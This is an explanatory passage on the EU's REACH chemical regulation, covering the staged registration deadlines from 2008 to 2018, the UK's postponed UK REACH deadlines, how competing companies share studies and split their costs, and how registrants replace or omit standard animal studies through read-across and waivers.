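The Commission could make only some of the changes ClientEarth wants through comitology. It could add studies to Annex VII or widen the criteria in Annex III, so that more old chemicals need the full set. But the 10-tonne threshold for the chemical safety report is in Article 14, and the rule that each company counts only its own tonnage is in Article 12. Changing either would take a new law, which would involve the European Parliament.

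## How chemicals already on sale were registered, 2008 to 2018

The EU gave companies extra time to register phase-in substances, those already on sale before REACH. Article 23 suspended the registration duty for these substances, including the "no data, no market" rule in Article 5, until 2010, 2013 or 2018. Companies could keep making, importing and selling them in the meantime. If the rule had applied to every chemical at once, companies would have had to stop selling most of the chemicals in use until they had filed dossiers. The European Commission later explained that the aim was to avoid overloading authorities and companies.

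### Pre-registration in 2008

To get the extra time, a company had to pre-register its substance between 1 June and 1 December 2008. Under Article 28, it had to give only its contact details, the identity of the substance, the tonnage band, the expected deadline and the names of any similar substances whose data might be useful. It did not have to supply hazard data. ECHA used the entries to bring together companies with the same substance so that they could share studies.

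A company that missed the window had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier and paid the fee, as ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008) warned. After the window closed, a company that reached one tonne per year for the first time could still pre-register, but it had to do so within six months and at least a year before the registration deadline.

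The Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations, according to Chemistry World. ECHA received about 2.75 million from 65,000 companies, an average of 42 each. Half of the pre-registrations counted by the closing date arrived in the last three weeks, and ECHA had to expand its computer system several times.

The entries covered about 150,000 substances, including every chemical on the EU's inventory of existing substances, according to ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008). ECHA had to delete entries that were not chemicals, such as "shoes".

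### The three deadlines

Tonnages in the table are per company per year. A company had to meet the earliest deadline that applied to its substance.

| Last day to register | Phase-in substances covered | Dossiers submitted | Substances registered for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if classified as very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects; 1 tonne or more if classified in the top two categories for cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm | 20,723 | 3,483 |
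| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | 9,084 | 2,998 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more | 33,363 | 7,462 |

The figures come from ECHA (2011), ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013) and ECHA's 2018 statistics. The substance counts cover only dossiers that ECHA had found complete when it published the counts.

The hazard criteria moved the deadline for some low-volume chemicals up to 2010, but only if someone had already identified the hazard. Below 100 tonnes a year, the chemicals the EU knew least about therefore had until 2018. A company selling 50 tonnes a year of an untested carcinogen, for example, had the same deadline as one selling the same amount of a harmless substance.

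ECHA had received 88,319 dossiers covering 21,551 substances by the final deadline, according to *Registration post 2018*, a presentation by an ECHA scientist (Braunschweiler, 2018). The often-quoted figure of nearly 90,000 registrations comes from this total, which includes about 5,400 dossiers that ECHA was still processing and isn't limited to old chemicals. The three deadlines account for 63,170 dossiers and about 14,000 substances. Much of the remainder covers substances that companies had notified under the pre-2008 rules for new chemicals. ECHA's table, as copied by Little Pro (2018), lists 9,958 registrations for 5,293 of these substances.

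### Why companies registered so few of the chemicals they pre-registered

Companies made about 44 pre-registrations for every dossier they filed by the three deadlines. Pre-registering required little information and failing to do it could halt production, so companies had good reason to pre-register anything they might need. ECHA attributed the excess mainly to several companies that entered every existing substance, and to suppliers and customers that each pre-registered the same chemical as a precaution. Some entries probably covered amounts below one tonne or substances outside the law's scope. Others came from companies that were not entitled to pre-register, according to ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January* (2008).

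The list of 150,000 was therefore a poor guide to the number of chemicals on sale. ECHA had forecast 30,000 substances and 90,000 dossiers, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). The dossier forecast was almost exact, but the number of substances was 28% lower than expected. Counting only old chemicals, companies registered about 14,000 by the deadlines, less than half the number the Commission had estimated in 2001.

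The 2001 estimate may have been too high. Many companies also dropped products after a business analysis, according to CIRS's *Data analysis of REACH registration from 2010-2018*. Others may have kept selling without a registration. Food Packaging Forum reported that an association of small businesses repeatedly raised this concern. Illegal sales probably explain only a small part of the gap, because inspectors found few missing registrations in 2019. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

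Companies' plans were unreliable even shortly before a deadline. A survey in spring 2010 identified the substances that companies meant to register that year. About 1,500 of them, or 30%, had not been registered by the deadline, according to ECHA (2011). For the 2013 deadline, companies did not register 933 of the 3,103 substances they had said they would, but they registered 828 others that were not in the surveys.

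### How well the staged deadlines worked

Staggering the deadlines made the work manageable. ECHA finished its completeness checks on time after all three deadlines, although about three quarters of the 2010 dossiers arrived in the last two months. With a single deadline, it might have received three times as many dossiers as it did in 2010.

The threat of exclusion was harder to carry out against chemicals already on sale, because removing one from the market can stop production at factories that use it. A new chemical without a dossier is launched late, but few customers depend on it yet. Before the final deadline in 2018, ten years after the registration rules took effect, a contact group of officials and industry bodies agreed on exceptional cases in which a company could file on time and supply missing information later. Companies made 638 applications on the ground that the basic hazard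 data required by Annex VII or VIII would not be ready, and 562 succeeded, according to ECHA.

These exceptions amounted to less than 2% of the 2018 dossiers, so the deadline still applied to almost all of them. ECHA rejected only 26 dossiers in the first months after the 2010 deadline and about 1% in 2018. This may be because companies took the threat seriously and filed complete dossiers, or because the completeness check, which ignores data quality, was easy to pass.

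With a fixed deadline, companies also benefit from filing on time, even if some of the studies don't exist yet. A total of 376 dossiers in 2013 contained 770 testing proposals, 563 of them for animal tests. Of the 2018 dossiers, 120 contained testing proposals, and ECHA had until 1 June 2022 to draft decisions on them, much longer than it gets for a new chemical.

Companies had less reason to update their dossiers once they had registered. In August 2018 Braunschweiler reported that 67% of all dossiers had never been updated, although the law requires updates. Dossiers that had just arrived for that year's deadline inflate this figure, since they made up more than a third of the total. Even if none of those had been updated, the share never updated among older dossiers would be just under half. ECHA had tightened its completeness check in 2016 and begun applying it to older dossiers. In the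 first rounds, companies were able to supply missing information, such as a study, and ECHA revoked some registrations. So at least some dossiers filed for the earlier deadlines had lacked data that companies could provide when pressed.

### Britain's repeatedly postponed deadlines

The UK had to repeat the registration of existing chemicals after Brexit. UK REACH replaced the EU law in England, Scotland and Wales at the end of 2020, while Northern Ireland still applies the EU version. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, but the data did not pass to the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) from Defra, the UK's environment ministry.

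HSE recognised the EU registrations of British companies, which it calls "grandfathering". HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)* lists what a company had to supply at first, including proof of the EU registration, the identity of the substance, and information on its manufacture and use. The company could submit the hazard studies later. HSE's *Notification of status as a GB-based downstream user or distributor* explains that British firms that had been buying from EU suppliers could defer registration by notifying HSE.

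A company that starts importing one of these old substances today may also enter the market without the usual data. If the companies registering the substance have not yet organised a joint dossier, the newcomer files waivers explaining why it can't provide all the test summaries (Jackson, 2026, *Navigating a New UK REACH Registration for an Existing Substance*). It must submit the full data by the same deadline as everyone else.

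The government has moved that deadline three times. The earlier dates below come from Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025).

| Year the dates were set | Largest volumes and most hazardous | 100 tonnes or more | 1 tonne or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 | October 2021 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| 2023 | 27 October 2026 | 27 October 2028 | 27 October 2030 |
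| 2026 | 27 October 2029 | 27 October 2030 | 27 October 2031 |

*The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) set the current dates, which took effect on 6 August 2026. The first group closely follows the EU's 2010 criteria but also includes any substance on the candidate list by 27 October 2027. Substances added to the list in the following year are due in 2030.

HSE has little to check in the meantime. Most dossiers it had received by the end of 2025 "contained little data", according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, so it checked only substances that had no EU registration before 2021. It completed 13 compliance checks in 2025, and six led to requests for more data. Since 2021 HSE has received only 116 registrations for such substances and has checked 51 of them, or 44%. The larger gap is the roughly 20,000 older substances, which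 HSE cannot usefully check until companies send the data.

Cost is the main reason for the delays. British companies would have to acquire the data, usually from former EU partners, and Defra estimates the one-off cost of full registration at about £2 billion (range £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion). Defra's *Consultation on UK REACH* reported concerns that companies might choose not to register, leaving fewer chemicals on the British market. In June 2026 the environment minister Emma Hardy told a parliamentary committee that imposing the full cost would be "as unacceptable to this Committee as it is to the Government" (Hansard, *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The committee approved the extension without opposition.

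The British government was unwilling to exclude unregistered chemicals from the market, so its threat to do so was not credible. The EU kept to its three registration deadlines. But Britain had a better excuse for delay, since the studies already existed in the EU and many of the safety measures based on them were in place.

Under the government's planned model, companies will also have to supply less when the new dates arrive. They will submit conclusions about a substance's hazards instead of the full supporting data, and HSE will be able to ask for more. Hardy said the aim was to cut the one-off cost by about 70%. Defra consulted on the legal text until 10 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*). Defra maintains that the model is consistent with "no data, no market".

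Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026), a coalition of environmental groups, objected that the repeated extensions had delayed controls on harmful chemicals. It also doubted that HSE could credibly depart from an EU hazard classification without seeing the studies behind it. Defra replied that there was no regulatory gap, because suppliers must still provide safety data sheets and labels, and employers must still control workplace exposure. It added that HSE classifies chemicals separately, without relying on registration dossiers.

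Defra's reply is strongest where Britain follows the EU, as the government intends to do unless it has compelling reasons not to. But Defra has acknowledged that UK REACH operates "much more slowly than EU REACH", so British controls can lag behind even when the evidence is already available in the EU. Where Britain wants to reach its own conclusion, HSE may have to ask companies for data that they don't have to buy under the new model.

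The extension also postponed the deadlines by which HSE must check at least 20% of dossiers. They are now October 2030, 2032 and 2036, so the last checks could come almost 16 years after UK REACH began.

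## How competing companies share data and register jointly

British companies would have to buy data for UK REACH because the studies in EU dossiers belong to the companies that paid for them. Inside the EU, a company that wants to sell a chemical its competitors have already registered also needs their studies, and they have little commercial reason to help. REACH requires them to share, on the principle of "one substance, one registration". Companies registering the same chemical normally rely on one set of hazard data and split the cost.

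CIRS Group, summarising ECHA's June 2026 report, counts 18,911 initial registrations between 2021 and 2025, but an average of only 361 new substances a year. About nine in ten initial registrations were therefore for a substance that another company had already registered.

### From inquiry to joint submission

Under Article 26, a newcomer must send ECHA an inquiry before registering that lists which of the required studies it would have to commission, with tests on vertebrate animals listed separately. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 5,131 inquiries in 2025.

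If someone has registered the substance in the past 12 years, ECHA sends the newcomer the registrants' names and addresses and tells it which relevant study summaries they have submitted. If nobody has registered it but several companies are asking about it, ECHA puts them in touch with each other. The companies then have to establish that their substances are the same, because two factories' products can contain different impurities and a study of one may not be valid for the other.

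One company, the lead registrant, files the shared hazard data on behalf of the rest. The companies choose the lead themselves, and the law gives it no authority over them. The other companies can file their own dossiers only after the lead has filed.

A company joining an existing group usually buys a letter of access. This contract lets it rely on the shared studies for its registration, generally without owning them or receiving the full reports. The lead then gives it an electronic code to enter the joint submission in ECHA's online system. Article 11 sets out what the companies file together and what each files alone.

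| How companies file it | Information |
|---|---|
| Jointly, through the lead registrant | Hazard classification and labelling; study summaries; testing proposals |
| Separately | The company's identity; the substance's identity; manufacture, uses and tonnage; brief exposure information at 1–10 tonnes |
| Jointly or separately, as they choose | Guidance on safe use; the chemical safety report |

Companies can submit the safety report jointly or separately, partly because it describes how customers use the chemical, which a supplier may not want its competitors to know.

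For phase-in substances, companies found each other through a substance information exchange forum, or SIEF. Under Article 29, everyone who had pre-registered the same substance belonged to its forum, along with others that held useful data. Members had to answer each other's requests for studies, jointly identify missing studies and arrange for them to be done. Companies filed an average of about 18 pre-registrations per substance in 2008, but many never went on to register, so only a small share of a forum's members might be willing to do the work.

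The forums formally ended on 1 June 2018, but the duty to share data continued. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reports that ECHA reminded companies at the time that they would still have to cooperate to keep their dossiers up to date.

### Splitting the cost of a study

A newcomer cannot sell its chemical without the data, and it may not repeat tests already done on animals. Without legal limits, the owner of a study could therefore charge almost any price. Articles 27 and 30 require companies to make every effort to set the costs of sharing data in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". A company has to share the cost only of studies that its own registration requires.

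The Commission set more detailed rules in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9. Companies must itemise and justify the cost of each study in their agreement, and include a way to adjust everyone's share when another company joins, as HBW Insight's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* reported. They must also itemise administrative costs, such as what the lead company spends on managing the dossier. If they cannot agree on a formula for sharing costs, each pays an equal share.

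For example, five companies, A to E, might each sell more than 100 tonnes of the same solvent a year and need a 90-day rodent study. A already owns one that cost €120,000. If they split the cost equally, each company's share is €24,000, so the other four pay A a total of €96,000. When a sixth company, F, joins, each share falls to €20,000. F pays that amount, and the group divides it among the five earlier members.

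| Company | Net cost with five members | Refund when F joins | Net cost with six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which owns the study | €24,000 | €4,000 | €20,000 |
| B, C, D and E, each | €24,000 | €4,000 | €20,000 |
| F | Not a member | None | €20,000 |

If the group had also spent €30,000 on administration, F would owe another €5,000, and the others would get €1,000 each. If F sold only 50 tonnes a year, it would not need the 90-day study and would pay towards that study only if its sales later passed 100 tonnes a year.

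F has benefited from joining late, because the others paid earlier and took the risk that nobody else would join. They may want to add a surcharge for this, but they would have to justify it, and they could not apply it only to competitors they wanted to keep out.

An equal split can be hard on small sellers. If F sells 110 tonnes a year, €20,000 comes to about €182 per tonne in its first year, compared with €4 for a competitor selling 5,000 tonnes. The group could instead charge by tonnage band, which each company has to declare to ECHA anyway. Charging by exact volume would be more precise, but the companies would then need a way to calculate their shares without telling each other how much they sell.

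### What competitors may tell each other

Competitors that meet to discuss a chemical could easily end up discussing its price. EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and REACH does not exempt registrants from it. Article 25 limits data sharing to technical information, mainly on the properties of substances, and bars registrants from exchanging information on production capacity, production or sales volumes, import volumes or market shares.

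Some joint work depends on sales volumes. To estimate how much of a solvent reaches rivers, for example, the group may need to know the total that all its members sell. Each member can give its figure to an independent trustee, who passes on only the total. This works poorly in a group of two, because each company can subtract its own sales from the total to find the other's.

A company that does not want competitors to know it plans to sell a chemical can appoint a third-party representative under Article 4 to deal with them. ECHA then normally does not disclose the company's name to the other registrants. The company remains responsible for the registration.

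Established suppliers in the same joint submission could also keep a new rival off the market by charging it too much for a letter of access. The itemised accounts make this harder, because the newcomer can see what it is paying for.

### Animal tests and disputes

Article 25 allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. If a relevant vertebrate study is already in a registration, a newcomer must ask for it and may not repeat it. For other tests, such as those on bacteria or algae, the newcomer may ask for the existing study or commission its own, so the owner has less power to overcharge.

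If negotiations fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA, but no earlier than one month after receiving the other registrants' contact details. ECHA examines whether each side made every effort to agree. If it finds in the newcomer's favour, it permits the newcomer to refer to the studies without the owner's consent. The newcomer still owes the owner a share of the cost, but ECHA does not set the amount. The owner can sue for payment in a national court.

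This procedure stops an owner from blocking a competitor permanently, but the owner can still delay it. Under Article 27, ECHA has a month to decide, and the existing registrant can ask for a further four-month delay to the newcomer's registration. A small importer about to lose a customer may prefer to pay an inflated bill rather than wait. ECHA reports that it handled all data-sharing disputes within the legal deadline in 2025, but that figure does not measure how many companies overpaid because they could not wait.

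During the phase-in period, study owners faced a stronger penalty. Under Article 30, a forum member that refused to share a study on vertebrate animals, or to prove its cost, could not register until it did so. The other members could register without the study, explaining why it was missing. They could repeat the test only if the owner still had not shared the study 12 months after they registered and ECHA decided that a repeat was necessary.

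### Data protection after 12 years

Owners can charge for a study for only a limited time. Under Article 25, any company may use a study summary for its own registration 12 years after it was submitted in a REACH registration. Each study has its own 12-year period, so a dossier can contain some data that are free to use and some that are not.

Studies filed by the 2010 deadline had lost their protection by 30 November 2022, and those filed by the 2013 deadline had lost it by 31 May 2025. Studies first submitted for the 2018 deadline stay protected into 2030. Much of the original data on the chemicals sold in the largest volumes is therefore already free for new registrants to use.

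If F had joined 13 years after A submitted the 90-day study, F would have paid nothing for the study, and the five earlier members would have received no refund. F would still have owed its share of the administrative costs and of any newer studies it needed. The exception covers only registration under REACH, so F would have needed the owner's permission to use the summary for other purposes, such as registering the solvent in another country.

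The time limit is a compromise. Companies need some protection if they are to pay for studies their competitors will also use, but permanent protection would let the first registrants keep charging newcomers long after recovering most of their costs.

### Weak studies and neglected updates

Sharing data saves money and animals. A standard 90-day rodent study uses at least 80 animals. If each of the six solvent companies had commissioned its own, they would have used at least 480 animals and spent €720,000. A group can also afford a better study than a small company could alone.

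The disadvantage is that every member depends on the same study, so if ECHA finds that the 90-day study does not meet the legal requirements, all six companies have the same gap. Between 2009 and 2025, ECHA's compliance checks covered 16,100 dossiers for 2,380 substances, or nearly seven dossiers per substance, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. Sharing a study also helps ECHA, since one new study can correct the whole group's data.

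The companies themselves have little incentive to look for faults. Suppose B discovers that the solvent study is poor and a replacement would cost another €120,000. If B reports the problem, it and five competitors will each have to pay €20,000, and the competitors may resent it. If B keeps quiet, ECHA may not notice for years, and B might have left the market by then. A member that has only a letter of access may never have seen the full study report, so it may not be able to judge the study's quality.

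The same problem arises when registrations need updating. Each registrant is legally responsible for keeping its own registration up to date, but the lead handles the shared data. Members can easily treat the letter of access as a one-off purchase and assume that the lead is following new research. The lead has to persuade competitors to pay for work they hoped was finished. If the lead stops selling the chemical, another member has to take over.

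More than half of registration dossiers have not been updated in the past five years, according to EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026). SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that ECHA's June 2026 report also names the lack of timely updates as a challenge. EEB wants the Commission to set a two-year interval for updates.

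The share of dossiers without an update does not measure how out of date the hazard data are. Most members' dossiers contain mainly their own company details, which may not have changed, and the lead registrant can update the studies for everyone by updating one dossier. Measuring neglect of the shared data would require counting lead dossiers separately and checking whether new evidence has appeared that they should include.

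### Companies that opt out

A company does not have to accept the lead's data. Article 11 lets it submit some or all of the hazard information itself if sharing would be disproportionately expensive, if sharing would reveal commercially sensitive information and substantially harm the business, or if the company disagrees with the lead about which information to submit. It must explain its reasons to ECHA. Under the 2016 rules it remains formally part of the joint submission, and it still may not repeat vertebrate tests.

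Opting out can improve the data. The lead registrant may have replaced a test with results from a similar chemical, and a member may reasonably think the two chemicals are not similar enough. But a company can cite the same legal ground, disagreement over the choice of information, when it wants to avoid paying for good studies and hopes ECHA will accept something cheaper.

The limited evidence suggests that companies that leave joint submissions provide poor data. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from such companies, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them non-compliant, CIRS Group reports. But ECHA had singled out this group for checking, and 13 dossiers are too few to give a failure rate for opt-outs in general. The results also don't show that opting out made the data worse, because ECHA finds many faults in the joint dossiers it selects too.

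ECHA's June 2026 report lists opt-outs and the expiry of data protection among the challenges for registration, according to CIRS Group's summary, which does not elaborate. The two may be connected, because as older studies become free to use, a company can assemble much of a dossier without paying its competitors and has less reason to help pay for newer studies. If ECHA has since ordered a better study from the joint registrants, a dossier built only from the free studies will lack it.

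Opt-outs also worry Humane World for Animals, an animal-protection group. It has asked ECHA to simplify data sharing so that companies do not leave joint submissions when doing so would lead to unnecessary animal tests. REACH already bans repeating vertebrate studies, but the ban does not help when the other registrants have met a requirement without an animal study and the departing company rejects their approach. There is then no existing study to share, and the company may propose a new one.

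## How registrants replace or omit standard studies

REACH lets a company that lacks one of the studies in the annexes use other evidence instead or, in some cases, omit the study and explain why. The law's term for such a justified departure from a standard requirement is an adaptation. A waiver is an adaptation that omits the study without substituting other data.

Adaptations are lawful and take priority over new animal tests, which Article 25 allows only as a last resort. Article 13, reproduced in *General obligation to register and information requirements* (2015), lets companies use other methods that meet the conditions in Annex XI. A dossier with hardly any new studies can therefore comply fully. A company that orders an animal study when it already has good alternative evidence may be breaking the rules.

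The company makes this judgement on its own. A missing study may be a legitimate omission or a gap in the data, depending on whether the company's reasons are sound. In many dossiers, nobody outside the company has checked those reasons.

### Exceptions for particular studies

Annexes VII to X list the standard studies in column 1 and, in column 2, the circumstances in which a company may omit a particular study, replace it or provide it later. The company has to state in the dossier which exception it is using and why.

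These are some of the exceptions for the larger studies in the August 2023 text.

| Study | A company may omit it if, for example |
|---|---|
| 90 days of repeated doses | A reliable 28-day study already shows severe toxicity, and the company can estimate from it the dose that would be harmless over 90 days |
| Reproduction and effects on the unborn | The chemical is a known carcinogen that damages genes, and the company has suitable safety measures in place |
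| Breakdown in surface water | The chemical breaks down readily or is highly insoluble in water |
| Build-up in fish | The chemical has little potential to build up, or is unlikely to reach water |
| Toxicity to soil organisms | The chemical is unlikely to reach soil |

The exceptions in the first two rows apply because the company already has evidence that the chemical is harmful. A substance that causes cancer by damaging genes already needs strict controls, and a further study would use many animals without changing much. The other exceptions in the table are based on evidence that the harm is unlikely.

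It is much harder to omit the reproduction studies on the ground that a chemical is harmless. The European Parliament and Council text requires a company to show no sign of toxicity in a comprehensive set of tests, prove that the body does not absorb the chemical, and show that there is no significant human exposure.

Chemists often judge whether a chemical will build up in fish by measuring how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A chemical that stays mostly in the water is unlikely to collect in fat. But some chemicals, such as the surfactants in detergents, can build up in other ways, so companies can't justify a waiver for these with a low octanol figure alone.

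### The general rules in Annex XI

Annex XI contains seven further grounds, which are not tied to a particular study. The wording of the last two comes from *Annex XI General rules for adaptation of the standard testing regime* (2006). The examples are hypothetical.

| Ground | What the company must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | The experiment dates from before June 2008, covers the main measurements of the standard test and lasted at least as long | A 90-day rat study from 1985 that did not follow today's laboratory quality rules |
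| Weight of evidence | Several independent sources together support a conclusion that none of them supports alone | A 60-day rat study combined with health records of exposed workers |
| Computer prediction | The model is scientifically valid and covers this type of chemical | An alcohol's toxicity to algae, predicted from data on similar alcohols |
| In vitro tests | The method is well developed; a negative result usually needs confirmation | A test on cells that reveals damage to chromosomes |
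| Similar substances (read-across) | The chemicals are alike in structure, and data on one can predict the properties of the other | Two solvents that the body turns into the same alcohol |
| Testing not technically possible | The chemical's own properties rule out the test | A chemical that catches fire in water, which cannot go into a fish tank |
| Low exposure | People and the environment have no significant contact with the chemical, or strict containment prevents it | A hardener locked permanently inside a plastic casing |

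For most of these grounds, the evidence must also be good enough to assess the chemical's risks or decide whether it needs a hazard label. A computer model that only flags a chemical as worth investigating does not meet that standard.

A positive result from an in vitro test, which uses cells or tissue outside a living animal, can indicate a hazard, but after a negative result the company normally still has to run the standard test. Cells in a dish may not process a chemical as a liver does, so the test can miss harm caused by the chemical's breakdown products. The company can skip the standard test if a validation study has established that the in vitro method is reliable for the purpose.

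Under the weight-of-evidence rule, if the combined evidence for a requirement is sufficient, the company must omit further tests on vertebrates for that requirement. It may still run tests that don't use vertebrates.

Companies can omit only some studies on the ground of low exposure, mainly those that begin at 100 tonnes a year, along with reproductive screening and, for smaller producers, the 28-day study. One way to qualify is to show that exposure is insignificant in every use and well below a safe level calculated from existing tests. But a company can't use a safe level from a 28-day study to justify omitting the 90-day study. It would need other suitable data, or proof that it keeps the chemical strictly contained throughout its life cycle.

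### How a read-across argument can fail

Read-across is the most common adaptation. It uses data on one chemical (the source) in place of a missing study on another (the target). *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* describes a successful case. Two companies had jointly registered N,N,4-trimethylpiperazine-1-ethylamine. They had results from ToxTracker, a cell test for genetic damage, and data on a related chemical, aminoethylpiperazine. Because of this evidence, ECHA did not request a study of genetic damage in live animals.

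Evidence that two substances have similar effects matters more than their structural resemblance. Suppose a company has a 90-day rat study of solvent A but none of solvent B, which differs only in its slightly longer carbon chain. The company argues that the body quickly converts both into the same alcohol, that this alcohol causes any toxic effects, and that B will therefore affect rats the same way A does.

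The similar structures make this plausible, but the argument depends on how fast the body converts B. If laboratory measurements show that B breaks down ten times more slowly, B itself will stay in animals' blood much longer, and the study of A doesn't test the effects of that exposure. In that case, the company has shown that the solvents have similar structures but not that it can predict B's effects from A's, and it still needs a 90-day study of B.

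The same argument can fail even if the chemistry is right. A 28-day study of A cannot replace a 90-day study of B, because the source study must last at least as long as the one it replaces. A study without a liver examination would also be a poor substitute if the standard test requires one.

Companies that use read-across must accept its unfavourable results too. If they group substances A and B, they have to classify and label both on that basis, so evidence that A damages the liver is also treated as evidence that B does.

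According to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, an analysis of cases up to 2015 found that ECHA had rejected or queried many read-across proposals because companies had not justified them well enough. The proposals often lacked a mechanism, an explanation of how the two chemicals come to have the same effect. ECHA developed a read-across assessment framework that lets its staff specify what is missing. The article reports that justifications and acceptance rates improved as companies began using the framework to prepare their dossiers.

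### How often companies use each route

Article 117(3) requires ECHA to report every three years on alternatives to animal testing. Its sixth report, from June 2026, covers registrations from 2008 to July 2025. The figures below come from CIRS's summary, *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives*.

| How companies met the requirement | Share |
|---|---|
| Experimental studies | 31.9% |
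| Read-across | 24.4% |
| Waivers | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 3.2% |
| Computer prediction | 2.7% |

The four kinds of adaptation add up to 36.7%, more than the share for experiments. CIRS describes these as shares of registrants, but they are more likely shares of individual data requirements, since one company can use several routes in the same dossier. The summary does not explain the remaining 31%.

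About half of the experimental studies date from before 2009. If old and new studies are spread evenly across the requirements, companies have met about one requirement in six with an experiment done since then. This low share doesn't show neglect, because the law requires companies to use existing data before testing more animals.

Routes vary by endpoint, the property a study measures:

- For the toxicity of a single dose and for toxicity to algae, experimental studies have a relatively high share.
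- For skin irritation, eye damage and skin allergy, most studies submitted since 2022 are in vitro. For skin irritation the figure is 89.4%.
- For repeated doses, reproduction and cancer, companies rely more on adaptations, especially read-across.
- For short-term toxicity to fish, companies mostly submit the traditional fish test, according to the animal-rights group PETA's *Report Shows Progress on Chemical Tests*, which also draws on the 2026 report.

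Regulators replaced animal tests for skin and eye damage by making the in vitro test the standard requirement. Companies now test on animals only if the in vitro test doesn't work for their chemical or gives an inadequate result. The high share of in vitro skin tests therefore doesn't show that companies have become keener on adaptations.

No single in vitro test can replace the animal study for the more complex endpoints. These studies use many animals, so companies have the strongest reasons to avoid them, and the harm they are meant to detect can take months or generations to appear. Read-across is therefore most common for these endpoints, where a wrong prediction could matter most.

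Earlier reports found similar reliance on alternatives. In 2017 ECHA examined 6,290 substances and found that for 89% of them, companies had used an alternative to an animal study for at least one endpoint, according to a press release republished by Wired-Gov. The fourth report, ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for REACH*, covered more than 12,000 substances and found experimental studies that followed the guidelines in the annexes in about 27% of cases. That is lower than the 31.9% in the 2026 report, but the two reports may have counted studies differently.

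None of these figures measures how many adaptations are valid, because a careful read-across counts the same as a one-line assertion that two chemicals are similar.

### The 2021 changes

The European Commission rewrote parts of the rules in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which has applied since 8 January 2022. The Commission presented the changes mainly as clarifications that would give a firmer legal basis to the way ECHA already assessed dossiers. Some also narrowed the arguments a company could base on the text.

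The Commission added a cut-off date for existing data of 1 June 2008, the day the registration rules began to apply. A company that ran an unconventional study in 2012 can no longer present it as existing data, though it may still be able to use the study as one source in a weight-of-evidence argument.

The earlier text on weight of evidence referred to an "assumption/conclusion" that a substance did or did not have a dangerous property. The new text requires a reasoned conclusion on the specific information requirement, and the company must consider what the standard study would have shown. Suppose three sources each suggest that a chemical does not harm the liver. A 90-day study would also have examined the kidneys, blood and other organs, so the company must now explain how its evidence covers those too.

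For read-across, companies must supply a detailed summary of each source study, an explanation of why the study predicts the target substance's properties, and scientific support for that explanation. The amendment also specifies how to compare substances whose composition can vary from batch to batch, such as plant extracts.

The Commission also restricted waivers based on low exposure. Under the old text, any company could omit the 28-day study on this ground, but now only a company that makes or imports less than 100 tonnes of the substance a year can. The Commission also ruled out several waivers that relied on the octanol figure alone.

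The European Commission acknowledged that companies might have to update existing dossiers as a result and gave them about six months before the rules applied.

### The dispute over thin justifications

Authorities complain that companies' justifications are often too weak. In 2017 ECHA called on industry to improve the quality of its alternative data, and CIRS still reports that read-across arguments often fail to meet the legal requirements. The environmental and health groups HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust agree. In their *Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI* (2025), they link the high number of non-compliant dossiers to adaptations and point out that dossiers generally contain too little about uses and exposure to support exposure-based waivers.

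Companies reasonably complain that they cannot easily predict what ECHA will accept. Those that registered in 2010 did so before ECHA developed its read-across framework, and the Commission rewrote the rules after all three deadlines had passed. It conceded in the amending regulation that some provisions were unclear. PETA reports that companies resort to animal tests because they worry regulators will reject newer methods.

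This explains some rejections better than others. A company could not have known in 2010 exactly how ECHA would assess a mechanism. But the original Annex XI already required adequate documentation, coverage of the standard test's main measurements and a long enough study. A company that offered only a resemblance between two chemical structures would not have met those requirements.

Animal-welfare groups have the opposite complaint, that animal tests are used too readily. Humane World for Animals' *Position on REACH revision* argues that animal testing is a "first resort in many cases" because regulators rigidly enforce long lists of animal studies. PETA (2025) wants companies to try the available adaptations before they may propose an animal test, and wants ECHA and the Member States to have the power to verify that they did.

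The number of animals used gives these groups a strong reason to press the point. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* (Čavoški, Holden and Lee, 2026) cites official figures showing that more than 15 million animals were used in regulatory testing in the EU between 2015 and 2023. Almost 40% of them, about six million, were used for chemical safety testing under REACH and other chemicals laws.

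The three legal scholars also argue that the courts have weakened the last-resort rule. Judges tend to defer to regulators on scientific questions and to apply the precautionary principle, which favours an animal study when the alternative evidence seems less certain. A company can therefore have to test on animals even when it has evidence that a hazard is unlikely.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an adequate substitute. An animal study records outcomes such as a change in organ weight, while many newer methods measure changes in cells or molecules that may come before the harm. A cell test could reflect human biology better than an animal study and still not supply the measurements that Annex XI requires companies to cover. The rules judge substitutes against the animal study, even though animals are an imperfect model of people.

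The environmental groups reply that regulators need evidence they can act on. Regulators can classify a chemical from in vitro results alone for only a few hazards, such as genetic damage. The groups argue that if companies could use a negative cell test to rule out a hazard, a positive one should be enough to classify the chemical.

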